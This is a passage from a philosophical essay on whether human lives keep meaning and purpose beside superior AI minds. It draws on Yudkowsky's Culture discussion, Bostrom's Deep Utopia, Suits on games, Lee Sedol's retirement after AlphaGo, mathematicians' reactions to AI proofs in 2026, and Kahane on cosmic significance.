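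The arithmetic works, but Anna now lives through one year while Ben lives through ten, which would be hard on a friendship. A later commenter objected that people would care a great deal about how fast they ran, and that society would split into groups that could hardly talk to one another. Some people would start ahead and stay ahead. Zubon thought it "an odd moral stance" to limit someone's intelligence because other people were not ready for it. Slowing Anna down for Ben's sake greatly restricts someone who has done nothing wrong, even though it isn't paternalism. Yudkowsky's remedy requires either this or some way of keeping Anna elsewhere.

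### Would people choose to live there?

Julian Morrison, another commenter, doubted that becoming a Mind was worth the trouble. He thought the Culture's real problem was a shortage of things for anybody to do, since humans can only dabble in obsolete skills and a Mind can only be a "celestial truck driver" or tinker with other people's civilisations. If he is right, people who gradually grew into Minds would still lack useful things to do.

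Yudkowsky asked Morrison what would count as something to do in any possible reality. Another reader thought Morrison's standard was too high, and that people could happily spend their time on sports or carving table legs. Banks would probably say the Minds are better placed than the humans, because their designers made them curious. The desire for new experience has largely taken over from the need to feel useful, and most of the galaxy is still unexplored. But a designer could presumably make a human curious in the same way, so the difference may be emotional makeup, not intelligence.

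Many readers would choose to live in the Culture. One commenter, who had not read the novels, asked to be sent there and said that anyone whose life lost its meaning there should modify himself and leave others alone. A reader of *The Culture novels as a dystopia* would "absolutely" live there, although he was appalled that most citizens choose to die. Another reader of the post thought that humans would ruin themselves if they made the important decisions. He said he would let the chess program Stockfish choose his moves if his life depended on a game against Garry Kasparov.

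These reactions show that the Culture appeals to people, but most of them address whether it would be better than life in 2008. Yudkowsky asked whether someone who could have the same health, wealth, freedom and prospects with or without the Minds would want them around. Similarly, a person might let Stockfish choose their chess moves to avoid certain death, but prefer to play their own game if nobody was going to die.

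It is hard to see how argument could settle the matter. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky was stating his own intuitions, which were unusual even among the blog's readers, and asked what the point was of hearing his "wish lists". Yudkowsky replied that when people disagree about what is worth having for its own sake, there may be little to do except describe the alternatives vividly and see which one they prefer. If so, the blog's narrow readership is again a problem.

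At least one reader did answer the question as Yudkowsky had put it. He would want the Minds, if only for diversity, and he saw no reason to care about losing the role of main character, because he was never going to have it. Most people could say the same. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since he says in *31 Laws of Fun* that competing with six billion other humans is already a problem for creatures whose ancestors lived in bands of about fifty. But a small-town dentist can be important to her patients without having a place in history, and she would lose that importance if a Mind opened a free and painless clinic next door.

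## Bostrom's solved world: purpose when no effort is needed

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning if people developed superintelligence safely and used it wisely. In the resulting solved world, human effort would have no practical purpose, and people could change their own bodies, moods and abilities as they pleased. A dentist who lost her patients to a free clinic today could still keep fit, learn Italian and bring up her children, but in a solved world machines could do all of that better too.

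The book is mostly a week of lectures by an older, fictional Bostrom. Students interrupt him, and a dean stops the last lecture before he can reveal the meaning of life. The real Bostrom has been more direct in interviews. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, he compares practical necessity to the shell that holds an insect's soft body together. People have to pay the rent and brush their teeth, and this gives their days structure. He wonders whether people would become "contented pleasure blobs" without such demands.

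### No jobs, and no reason to go to the gym

Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work, from deep redundancy, in which they also remove the practical point of what people do in their spare time.

Under shallow redundancy, people might still want more than they have. Two billionaires can't both own the world's longest yacht, however rich they become. But their desire for longer yachts doesn't create jobs for people if machines build yachts better and more cheaply. A few jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom suggests priests, prostitutes and politicians. The writer Calum Chace adds that people would lose even jobs that require a conscious worker if conscious machines arrived.

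Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as the easier problem. His solution is a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation. Hammerton (2024) finds this persuasive in a review that is also titled *Deep Utopia*. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Bostrom also points out that retired people and children don't have jobs, and nobody considers this a failure.

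Deep redundancy threatens hobbies too. One way to test an activity is to list a person's reasons for doing it, cross out those a machine could satisfy without her, and see which remain.

Bostrom imagines tiny robots that condition people's bodies while they sleep, so a man who runs to lower his blood pressure would have no reason to get up early. Someone who runs because he likes the hills at dawn would still have a reason, though he may have liked them partly because he thought the running was doing him good. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* attributes to Bostrom the view that many activities we value for themselves have a large practical component and lose their appeal without it.

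Study is harder to replace. As Bostrom explained to Bi, a machine that put Italian directly into someone's brain would first have to read the connections between her brain cells, perhaps trillions of them. It would then have to work out what they encode, decide how to add Italian without damaging her memories or personality, and physically make the changes. He thinks this would take a mature superintelligence. Once it was possible, a woman who wanted Italian in order to talk to her mother-in-law would not need a textbook. Someone who enjoyed working things out would still need one, but she would have to keep turning down the quicker method. Bostrom suggests that ignorance might become scarce, and that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later.

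Parents might also become unnecessary, though few think of parenting as a means to anything. Arena Magazine describes Bostrom's example of an AI nanny that is emotionally responsive, endlessly stimulating and "flawed in all the right ways". If a child would be better off with the nanny, a father who insists on doing the job himself always does the child some harm. Bostrom replies in the interview with Bi that a relationship between two people is worth continuing for its own sake, so a child whose father was replaced by a robot would have lost him even if nobody noticed.

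This reply works well for a six-year-old who loves her father, but less well for a newborn, who has hardly any relationship to continue and could form one with the nanny instead. Having a human parent may be good for a child, but then the nanny is not better in every respect, and the example needs changing. Chace also points out that parenting would take up too little of a very long life to give it its purpose. Twenty years would be 2 per cent of a thousand-year life.

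### Bostrom's five answers

Bostrom gives five answers to the problem of purpose, and The Independent calls them his "five rings of defence". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, arranges Bostrom's solutions by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating. Someone who doesn't mind a life of drugged happiness can stop at the first, while someone who wants to make a difference to others has to go on to the last.

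Bostrom's first answer is pleasure. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress, and that they might change their minds if they could sample the pleasures of a solved world. He said on Clearer Thinking that pleasure might be the single most important thing. Anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine will want more than pleasure.

His second answer is rich experience, which he calls experience texture. People could take pleasure in something worth attending to, such as a beautiful painting, a mathematical truth or another person's goodness. This meets part of Nozick's objection, because the painting and the truth are real. People could also get better at appreciating such things. Alexander asks whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art, and quotes Bostrom's suggestion that humbler pleasures are more renewable.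 The 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one from a century earlier.

But a person who only contemplates things is still a spectator. The third answer is therefore activity for its own sake, such as walking the dog or playing the piano to an empty room. People could easily enjoy such things forever by editing their own minds. Chace describes Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) who has altered himself to delight in carving chair legs. Peer has made hundreds of thousands and isn't bored. Bostrom concludes that technology could abolish the feeling of boredom, but a life like Peer's would still be boring. Whether that is bad for someone who never feels bored is the same dispute that Nozick's machine provokes.

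The fourth answer is artificial purpose, and Bostrom's example is golf. A golfer has no practical need to get a ball into 18 holes, and Bostrom emphasises that her goal must include limits on how she achieves it. If she only wanted the ball in the hole, she could drop it in by hand or ask a machine to. In a solved world, people would similarly have to adopt goals such as building a boat without the machine's help.

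Bostrom's fifth answer, for people who find golf a poor substitute for being useful, is that some purposes would still depend on a particular person. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed him for Clearer Thinking, suggested the example of a wedding speech, and Bostrom agreed that such cases are common. An AI could write a better speech, but the friend who asked you to speak wanted yours. If a family has lit candles on the same evening for three hundred years, a robot that lit them would not be continuing the tradition. Sending a substitute would likewise break a promise to visit someone. Bostrom expects such reasons to be more prominent in a solved world, because hunger, disease and injustice would no longer take up most of our attention, as they rightly do now.

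Greenberg's wedding speech seems to be the best of these examples. The friend wants the speech for her own reasons, and nobody created that wish just to give the speaker something to do. But a speech is a small contribution, and a surgeon who no longer has patients may be glad to speak at weddings and still feel that she used to do more for people.

### The Everest pledge

People might be able to create larger purposes of this kind on demand. In Bostrom's simplest case, one person cares about satisfying another's preferences, and the other person prefers that the first do some particular thing unaided. The first person then has a real reason to do it, and no machine can do it instead. Bostrom admits that this version is "a bit hokey".

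In Alexander's more dramatic version, Maria pledges to be miserable for a year unless Tom climbs Everest on foot. If she can't make herself miserable by willpower, she uses the solved world's technology. Tom now has to make the climb to save her from misery. Maria makes a difference too, because she has given Tom a purpose.

If Tom's failure really would make Maria miserable, her happiness depends on what he does, and sending a robot to the summit in his place would not help her. Tom is needed by any ordinary test, and if he cares about her, he has something to lose.

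But Maria would have been happy if she had never made the pledge, so when Tom reaches the top, he only returns her to where she started. He is like a fireman who puts out a fire that his friends lit to give him something to do. He really does rescue the town, but it would have been no worse off if his friends had never lit the fire.

Tom may also fail. If he has a 70% chance of reaching the summit, the pledge gives Maria a 30% chance of a miserable year, or about three and a half months of misery on average. The arrangement is worthwhile only if the purpose it gives them both outweighs that misery. Maria could avoid it by cancelling the pledge when Tom turns back in a storm, as any decent friend would want to. But if Tom knows beforehand that she will cancel it, he isn't saving her from anything, so the pledge has to be cruel, empty, or partly both.

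Alexander finds the scheme "a little gimmicky" and suggests that a competition such as the World Cup would be a more natural version. Millions of people will be truly sad if their team loses, though nobody planned this and they made no pledge to help the players. However, a supporter in a solved world could presumably have the sadness removed.

A request from someone who has died would be harder to cancel. Alexander gives the example of a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. Only they can do it, and she can no longer release them. But it is doubtful whether remembering her makes her any better off, so this purpose is secure partly because it may benefit nobody.

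### The case for games

Some philosophers think artificial purpose needs no apology. Bernard Suits published *The Grasshopper* in 1978, a dialogue in which the idle insect of Aesop's fable defends a life of play. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His fuller definition has four parts:

- The player tries to bring about some state of affairs that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
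- She uses only the means that the rules permit.
- The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.
- She accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible.

Suits then imagines a utopia where machines supply every material good on request and scientists have nothing left to discover. One of its inhabitants wants to build houses by hand. He could have a house at once but chooses the slower way for the sake of building, so his carpentry has become a game. Suits's Grasshopper concludes that game-playing is the only thing left to do in utopia, and therefore the ideal of existence.

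Not everything people did by hand in a solved world would be a game. A father may change nappies out of love for his son, although the nanny is better at it. He hasn't accepted the inefficiency just to make nappy-changing possible, so what he does doesn't meet the fourth part of the definition. Suits also had doubts about his utopia. At the end of the dialogue, the Grasshopper has a vision in which most people cannot bear to think that they are only playing. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones, and finally ban the machines.

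John Danaher, a legal scholar who also writes philosophy, is more cheerful. In Mindscape's *John Danaher on Our Coming Automated Utopia* (2020), he defines work as using one's skills for an economic reward, so he can welcome the end of work without wanting people to stop doing things. In *Automation and utopia* (2019), he argues that people free from need could flourish by inventing games and exploring virtual realities. He also considers a future in which people merge with machines and so remain useful. According to Dublin Review of Books, he rejects it because it would make people too dependent on technology and would still require them to work.

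In an earlier essay for IEET, an emerging-technology think tank, Danaher bases his case on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's analysis of why games are good. Hurka thinks that succeeding at something difficult is valuable in itself, and that games show this clearly because their goals are usually trivial. Nobody needs a golf ball to be in a hole, so any value in golf must come from playing it.

Gwen Bradford developed this idea in *Achievement* (2015). She defines an achievement as a difficult process that leads to a product, which the person causes competently and not by luck. In her view, difficulty depends on how much effort something takes. The effort is valuable because it exercises the will and the ability to reason, which she regards as central human capacities. Running a marathon is therefore an achievement even though a taxi could cover the distance faster.

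If Bradford is right, people's achievements do not become worthless because a superintelligence can do the same tasks easily. But a superintelligence could make achievements rarer by making people stronger. A climber who accepted a body that could reach the summit of Everest in half an hour without sweating would achieve very little by climbing it. She would have to find a harder mountain or decline the new body. A scientist who develops a vaccine exercises her will and reason, as the climber does, but she also prevents people from dying, and a game cannot replace that.

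*Work, Play, Reality*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, suggests that the main value of games may be play rather than achievement. Children can have a wonderful afternoon digging a hole on a beach, and the value of that afternoon does not seem to come from the hole they made. If so, a solved world could still be full of good games, but they would not make up for the loss of the achievements people used to find in their work.

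Christopher Yorke has a more basic worry, which Danaher reconstructs in Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). He doubts that anyone could design games good enough to prevent boredom in Suits's utopia, and he argues more generally that such a utopia is unintelligible. The second point is more serious, because people who could edit their own moods could simply remove their boredom. Similarly, Alexander can imagine sports, communities and rituals in a solved world, but is not sure that he could write a story in which its inhabitants were recognisably happy and led meaningful lives. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because people can struggle to imagine life in a society very different from their own, as a medieval peasant would have if asked to write about a software company.

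### If the result is known beforehand

Alexander also doubts that sport would survive a complete understanding of the human body. Suppose a computer could read a weightlifter's genes, prescribe the perfect training regimen and calculate exactly how much she would lift in two years. The few people with the best genes would then compete to follow their regimens perfectly, and someone who missed a session to attend his mother's funeral would lose the gold medal to someone who hadn't missed any.

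Team sports would be harder to predict because of things like gusts of wind, so a computer might only be able to give one baseball team a 78.6 per cent chance of winning. But if athletes had artificial bodies, the richest might buy the best ones. Officials could ban some bodies, but Alexander thinks that they would struggle even to define an unfair advantage, and that most of the talent in sport would go into arguing about the rules.

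His argument is stronger against sport as a contest than against sport as an achievement. Most people who enter a marathon already know they won't win, and many can guess their finishing time to within a few minutes, but they still have to run the race. Perfect prediction would remove the hope of surprising oneself, which is part of why people train, but not the effort on which Bradford's account relies. People could also agree not to look at the forecasts, although this might take discipline over years of training.

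### Losses that can be undone

The idea of a safe and painless game suggests a broader objection, that stakes people can cancel at will are not stakes. If a climber in a solved world falls into a crevasse, she can call for help and be safe in bed a second later, so she has nothing to lose, however dangerous the fall feels. Disappointment is not a stake either, because she can delete it. As Yudkowsky argued in his laws of fun, even a climber who never called for help would know that she could. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where no rescue is available, which would restore the danger.

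The objection is right about the danger, but it is wrong if it means that nothing is at stake. The climber who called for help did not climb the mountain. A machine can restore her health and good mood, and could give her a false memory of the summit, but it can't make it true that she got there by herself. If reaching the summit by herself was worth something, she has lost something that nobody can give back.

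However, she can try again next week. In a life of many thousands of years, she could try every spring until she succeeded, so she would lose only time by failing. Only things that happen once would still be at stake, such as being the first to climb a new route or giving the speech at a friend's wedding. Hardly any games are like this, since players can nearly always have a rematch.

### Making good things, or loving them

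Some philosophers would say that people in a solved world would lead meaningless lives even if they were content and had pleasure, beauty, golf and traditions. Hammerton reports that Bostrom accepts this follows from the theory of Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life. Metz's theory is that a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Hammerton explains that people can no longer do this if human effort is redundant.

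That last step may be too quick. A man who bakes bread for his neighbours has fed them, even if a machine would have done so had he stayed in bed, just as the lifeguard made the rescue even though a faster swimmer was on the beach. But if the machine's bread would have been better, his baking leaves his neighbours with slightly less to enjoy, and it is odd to say that it makes his life more meaningful. Metz's requirement would be easier to meet if the neighbours particularly wanted his bread, which leads back to Bostrom's fifth answer.

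Bostrom himself replies that a person can also be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it. A solved world would contain more good things and leave more time to appreciate them, so it might be a better place than ours for this kind of meaning. He develops a theory that a meaningful life needs an encompassing purpose beyond the person's everyday concerns, but doesn't need to produce anything good. Chace credits this theory to Metz, whereas Hammerton presents it as Bostrom's.

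Bostrom's reply has some merit. Many religious traditions honour people who spend their lives in contemplation, and few of their admirers judge them by what they produce. But we usually expect love to lead to action when action is possible. A man who adored his children but never did anything for them would be an odd example of a loving father, unless they already had everything he could provide. In a solved world, everyone would have that good excuse for not acting. Their love might be just as sincere, but they would have much less to do for the people they loved.

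The theory Bostrom has to answer is contested. In *Assessing Lives, Giving Supernaturalism Its Due, and Capturing Naturalism*, Metz (2015) replied to 13 critics whose discussion of his book filled more than 225 pages of a journal. Hammerton objects that Bostrom offers a plausible alternative without defending it against its rivals. Bostrom also says that the pleasures of a solved world might make up for a lack of meaning, but never explains how to weigh one against the other.

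How much this matters depends on the alternative. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that eliminating everything that makes people and animals suffer might be reason enough to want a solved world. Someone choosing between that world and one with childhood leukaemia doesn't need to weigh pleasure against meaning precisely. But if people could have the cures and then decide how much else to hand over to machines, they would need at least a rough idea of how much comfort to give up for the chance to be useful, and Bostrom doesn't provide one.

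Agatonović (2025) objects more fundamentally that the thought experiment overlooks how closely meaning and values are tied to work, through which people have traditionally realised themselves. He warns that humanity could end up enslaved by its own ideas in a world dominated by autonomous machines. His claim about work is too strong if work means paid employment, as it does for Danaher, because parents and amateur musicians find meaning in unpaid activities. The claim is much more plausible if work means any effort to make or improve something, but then it is hard to say that Bostrom overlooked it, since by deep redundancy he means the loss of any need for such effort.

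Bayesian Investor has the opposite complaint, that Bostrom worries too much about purpose. Bostrom's question comes naturally to academics in rich Western countries, but some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which he mentions only briefly. Someone who lived for millions of years might well stop caring whether anyone needed her. It would be hard to call that a loss if she reached that view slowly and for her own reasons, but she would be more like Sledge after his operation if a machine had adjusted her feelings one night because it detected she was restless.

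## Go, chess and mathematics: human standing beside better minds

Lee Sedol faced a mind better than his own at the thing he cared about most. He was one of the world's strongest players of Go, a board game in which two people try to surround territory with black and white stones. In March 2016 he lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. He retired from professional Go in November 2019, aged 36. According to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019), he had won 18 international and 32 domestic events in a 24-year career.

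He left by choice. Programs did not enter his tournaments, and he could have kept playing against people. CNN (2019) reported his explanation: "I'm not at the top, even if I become the number one".

Lee gave reasons other than rank in 연's interview *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생* ("A Go life shaken by AlphaGo", 2026). He had expected to advance the game's technique and to guide and inspire others. He could hardly do that while he was trying to understand the programs and keep up with them, so being a player lost its meaning for him. He had also learned Go as an art, which has no right answers, but players now studied from what amounted to an answer sheet. In a 2024 interview, which Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* summarises, he said that people had lost much of their awe of originality since AI appeared.

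The existence of a stronger player explains only part of Lee's unhappiness. If DeepMind had never used AlphaGo again after the match and nobody had built another program like it, Lee would still have known that he was not the best player. But younger professionals would have kept studying his games, and they would have had no program to show them the best moves. Most of what he described in 2026 was losing a role, and this happened because other players had something better to learn from.

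Lee is only one player, and his loss was watched around the world. Other professionals kept playing, and he has since become more hopeful about the game. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* describes a March 2026 event in Seoul where he said that "the human game can continue." He also said that human moves have always contained a player's personality and emotions, and that AI has neither.

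### How people played afterwards

Chess players have lived with superior machines for longer than Go players have. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now run a program that would beat any human. People still play. Membership of the website Chess.com passed 100 million in December 2022. Many of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic and a popular television drama brought in many beginners, so the figure does not show that strong machines attract people to chess, but they evidently don't have to drive people away. Go has no comparable count, because its players are spread across many clubs and servers in China, Japan and South Korea.

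There is better evidence on how well people play. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move it rated best. If KataGo's move would have given a player a 52% chance and her own gave her 49%, her move scored 97 out of 100.

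Scores hardly improved for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017. Ordinary moves scored about 0.6 points higher after the change than before it, allowing for who was playing and how far the game had gone. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply added up, a player who had improved by this much would be about 18 percentage points more likely to beat an opponent who hadn't.

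Professionals also became more adventurous. In each game, the researchers looked for the first move that produced a sequence not in their records. After 2016, players made these new moves earlier in the game and played better ones. New moves used to score about 0.6 points less than other moves, but the gap shrank to about 0.1.

To test whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found that the rest had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and players could hardly have memorised the right replies there, because 99% of games have left every known sequence by move 21. The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw a program, so it cannot prove that AI caused the improvement, but it is difficult to think of any other change in Go at the time that could explain it.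 KataGo's evaluations may also favour players who have picked up a machine's style, but they are still more reliable than human ones because KataGo plays better than any human.

These results seem to conflict with Lee's remark about originality, though perhaps both are right. Players try more new things than they used to, but a spectator who sees a brilliant move can check it against a program in seconds and may suspect that the player learned it from one.

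서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026) reports a lecture in which Lee said that AI had widened the gap between the best players and the rest, because the best were better at using it. A professional below the top level may therefore have improved and still lost ground to the best human players.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians had much less time to adjust. In July 2026, after a weekend's work with AI, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when certain equations can be reversed. The AI company OpenAI then announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, and in October it released 722 papers with results from an unreleased model. On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, claimed to have solved the generalised Riemann hypothesis,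 which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

Some of these results may turn out to be wrong. The Nautilus essay *From Solving to “Digesting”*, by a mathematician with 45 years' experience, notes that OpenAI has already retracted some of its papers because of mistakes. The Riemann proof is about 250,000 pages long, and human mathematicians will need some time to satisfy themselves that it is correct.

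Many mathematicians have reacted with grief. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medal winner, cried when OpenAI published its October papers, because they solved many of the problems he had been working on. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, says he soon recovered. He compared himself to someone who naturally weeps when their house is destroyed but can build another just as beautiful. A mathematician in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) warned that unless the field adapts, "there's just no more math in 50 years".

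Others were angry. On 11 September, a group of 25 Fields Medallists published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, says they meant a misalignment between the technology industry and their field. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He pointed out that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and he expects groups of mathematicians to interpret the machines' proofs in the same way.

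Part of the distress is about careers. In The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, said that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and that young researchers had had little time to adapt. A young mathematician whose thesis problem is solved overnight by AI has lost something even if she never cared about being the best. Better funding or longer contracts could help her, but they wouldn't bring back the problem.

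Many mathematicians have responded that solving problems was never the point. Terence Tao, another Fields Medallist, argued in a lecture in October that problem-solving is only a means to broader ends, and that further "blind optimization" of it harms mathematics. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT propose that the profession give up its "ownership culture", in which mathematicians gain standing through priority and publications, and reward understanding, judgement, vision and communication instead.

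The idea that understanding matters more than proving theorems is older than the machines that prove them, though its recent popularity may seem suspiciously convenient. For a century, according to the essay in Nautilus, mathematicians gave the most prestige to whoever proved the theorem. They came to emphasize understanding just as machines began to prove theorems. But William Thurston, also a Fields Medallist, had argued in 1994 that the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and that counting theorems was a poor way to judge it.

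Two results from the summer show why the difference matters. According to Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney, Alpöge's counterexample revealed that people had been thinking about the Jacobian conjecture in the wrong way, and mathematicians quickly understood it. Enormous progress on Hadamard matrices, square arrays of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, followed a month later, but with no indication of how it had been achieved. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University has complained that the ideas in the AI proofs she has examined are hard to find, so someone has to extract them.

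That job may not last, since a company that trains models to find answers could presumably train them to explain the answers too. People would still have their own understanding of the proof, which nobody else can do for them. A machine could explain a theorem to a thousand people without any of them understanding it less because the others do too, whereas only one person or team can be first to prove it.

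### Worth, significance and usefulness

Some of these losses are easy to confuse with a loss of worth. A person's worth is how much their life and what happens in it matter in themselves. It does not depend on being useful to anyone or, unlike significance, on what else has value. A toothache hurts as much in a hospital full of earthquake victims as it does on an ordinary day, but the doctors would be right to make the patient wait longer.

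The philosopher Guy Kahane's *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013) bases an argument about humanity's place in the universe on the difference between value and significance. It argues that the size of the universe, which often makes people feel insignificant when they look at the night sky, is irrelevant because nearly all of that space contains nothing of value. A person in agony matters as much in a vast empty hall as in a cupboard. If we are alone, humans and other animals may be the only things in the universe that matter, and our significance is immense, but it is much smaller if there are many other civilisations.

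Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, had thought that scale made little difference to significance, because a large universe does not reduce the intrinsic value of anything in it. He notes that Kahane does not dispute this point about value. Kahane adds that a thing's significance can fall while its value stays the same.

Kahane wrote about aliens and God, but one can apply his argument to artificial minds with some crude arithmetic. Suppose there are eight billion people, each with a value of 1, and, ignoring animals, nothing else has value. Then somebody creates a million artificial minds, each with a value of 100,000.

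| | People alone | With the artificial minds |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one human life | 1 | 1 |
| Value of all human lives | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Value of everything | 8 billion | 108 billion |
| Humanity's share | 100% | 7.4% |

No human life has become less valuable, but humanity's share of total value has fallen by more than nine tenths. The new minds did not have to be superior to cause this, since a hundred billion ordinary people on other planets would have reduced the share by the same amount.

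Kahane also thinks some things are more valuable because they are rare, such as an antique statue when no others like it survive. Human intelligence may have some extra value of this kind, which it would lose if machines had minds as well. But this is only part of our value, and a broken leg would still be just as bad for the person who had it.

One person's share of the total falls from one part in eight billion to one part in 108 billion, a change too small for her to notice. As Kahane says, adapting Sartre, "insignificance is other people", and anyone who can bear to be one of eight billion humans is already used to having a tiny share. Being humanity's best Go player, or belonging to the only species that can prove theorems, is a rarer distinction and therefore easier to lose.

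It is also hard to say why anyone should regret the fall in humanity's share. The share falls only because the total rises from 8 billion to 108 billion, so anyone who wanted to protect it would have to prefer a universe with much less value. Parents don't usually regret having a second child because the first is now a smaller share of what they love.

But the first child does get less of their attention. Kahane defines significance partly by how much attention something merits, and if attention or resources are scarce, a smaller share could have practical consequences. For example, someone might argue that the artificial minds should have most of the energy because they matter more. A benevolent superintelligence would have plenty of attention to give, but not necessarily unlimited energy. I think this is a better reason to worry about significance than wounded pride.

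If the machines have no value of their own, both columns of the table are the same. On Kahane's account, such machines could still be very important because of the value they bring about. He says that if humans are alone in the universe, what we do decides how good or bad it is overall. A machine that ran everything would take that responsibility from us. But in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* he argues that a thing can be important without having much causal impact. A newborn baby, for example, can be the most important person in a house without doing anything for anyone.

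### A perfect God

Luck used the comparison with God against Sparrow's argument about domination. Philosophers of religion have a parallel debate about meaning. In *Should We Want God to Exist?* (2011), Kahane asked whether a reasonable person could hope that God does not exist. He thought it would be hard to show that a perfectly good being would make the world worse as a whole. But if a particular person's life gets its meaning from complete independence, or from having thoughts that nobody else can know, God's existence might make that life less meaningful.

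In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Kahane adds that God would threaten humanity's significance too, contrary to the common belief that we are doomed to be insignificant without God. A being of infinite value would make our value negligible by comparison, and there might be angels between God and us. In the table, the value of everything would become infinite and humanity's share would fall to zero, but each human life would still have a value of 1.

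A believer can reply that being worse off in one respect does not make a person worse off overall. The woman who wanted privacy would lose it, but she might gain justice, company and eternal life. Most people may be better off with that exchange. It is less obviously good for her if privacy is what makes her life meaningful, because she might then find eternal life pointless.

Billions of people have believed they lived under a perfect mind, and many of them regarded this as the main source of meaning in their lives. They believed that the most important being in existence had made them and loved them, so they mattered to someone whose opinion could hardly count for more. This is some evidence about what people feel, but it doesn't establish whether their lives really were more meaningful. And a machine without feelings couldn't love anyone, however well it looked after them.

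The comparison also fails because a superintelligence would be new. If God exists, he always has, so the woman who thought she was completely independent never was, and she would lose only an illusion by learning the truth. A superintelligence would take away independence that people really had. And whatever believers think God does, he has generally left people to prove theorems and win games of Go themselves. God could make us less significant without making us less useful, whereas a machine with no value of its own could make us less useful without reducing our significance.

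### If someone else does it better

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that it is very likely a mistake to think a task is meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, he says, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. He might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster, and it doesn't matter to him that someone somewhere is much better at it. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on very difficult projects.

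In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeats that purpose does not depend on being the best, and says that society needs to break the link between producing economic value and feeling worthwhile. He also worries about people whose lives might be "good" but lack freedom or "any pride of accomplishment" because an AI tells them what to do and say at every moment. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in a reassuring answer, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

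The argument is convincing for cycling. A slow cyclist who reaches the top has still climbed the mountain, and on Bradford's account of achievement her effort counts for as much as before. The same goes for an amateur who plays Go at her local club. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol made little difference to her, because she was never going to beat him herself.

It works less well for roles in which the point is to be first. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, about five weeks after Roald Amundsen. Amundsen's success did not make the journey any less difficult for Scott's party, but Scott had wanted to be first. Amodei compares the projects of the future to today's research projects, and research often resembles Scott's expedition more than cycling. Etingof and Gerovitch say that AI can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour. Someone who spent six years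 on a proof that a machine had already produced might learn a great deal and be proud of her work, but she would not have discovered anything new to the world.

Mathematics is endless, so there will always be something left to discover, but being first is valuable only if the result was worth finding. Anyone can multiply two random forty-digit numbers and be almost certain that no human has done that calculation before, but nobody cares about the result. A superintelligence would presumably get to most of the results worth finding before we did, unless it chose to leave some for us.

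Few people discover anything important, so this exception may not cover many lives. Far more people do work whose point is that others can rely on it. One example is a hospital pharmacist who checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. She has never minded that there are better pharmacists in other cities, because they aren't at her hospital when a prescription needs checking. Amodei's argument depends on the better person being somewhere else. If a program in her own hospital catches every mistake she would catch, and some she would miss, she can keep checking prescriptions, but her checks no longer make any patient safer.

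The program would have this effect only if the hospital installed it. Otherwise her patients would depend on her as much as before, though some would die of mistakes that it would have caught. Once the hospital installs it, she cannot reasonably ask anyone to switch it off for her sake. Amodei would probably tell her to look for meaning in her relationships instead. That may be good advice, but he would be accepting that her job no longer gives her what it used to, and the advice will help her most if somebody outside the hospital still needs her.

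## Nursing homes, volunteers and artificial companions: being needed by other people

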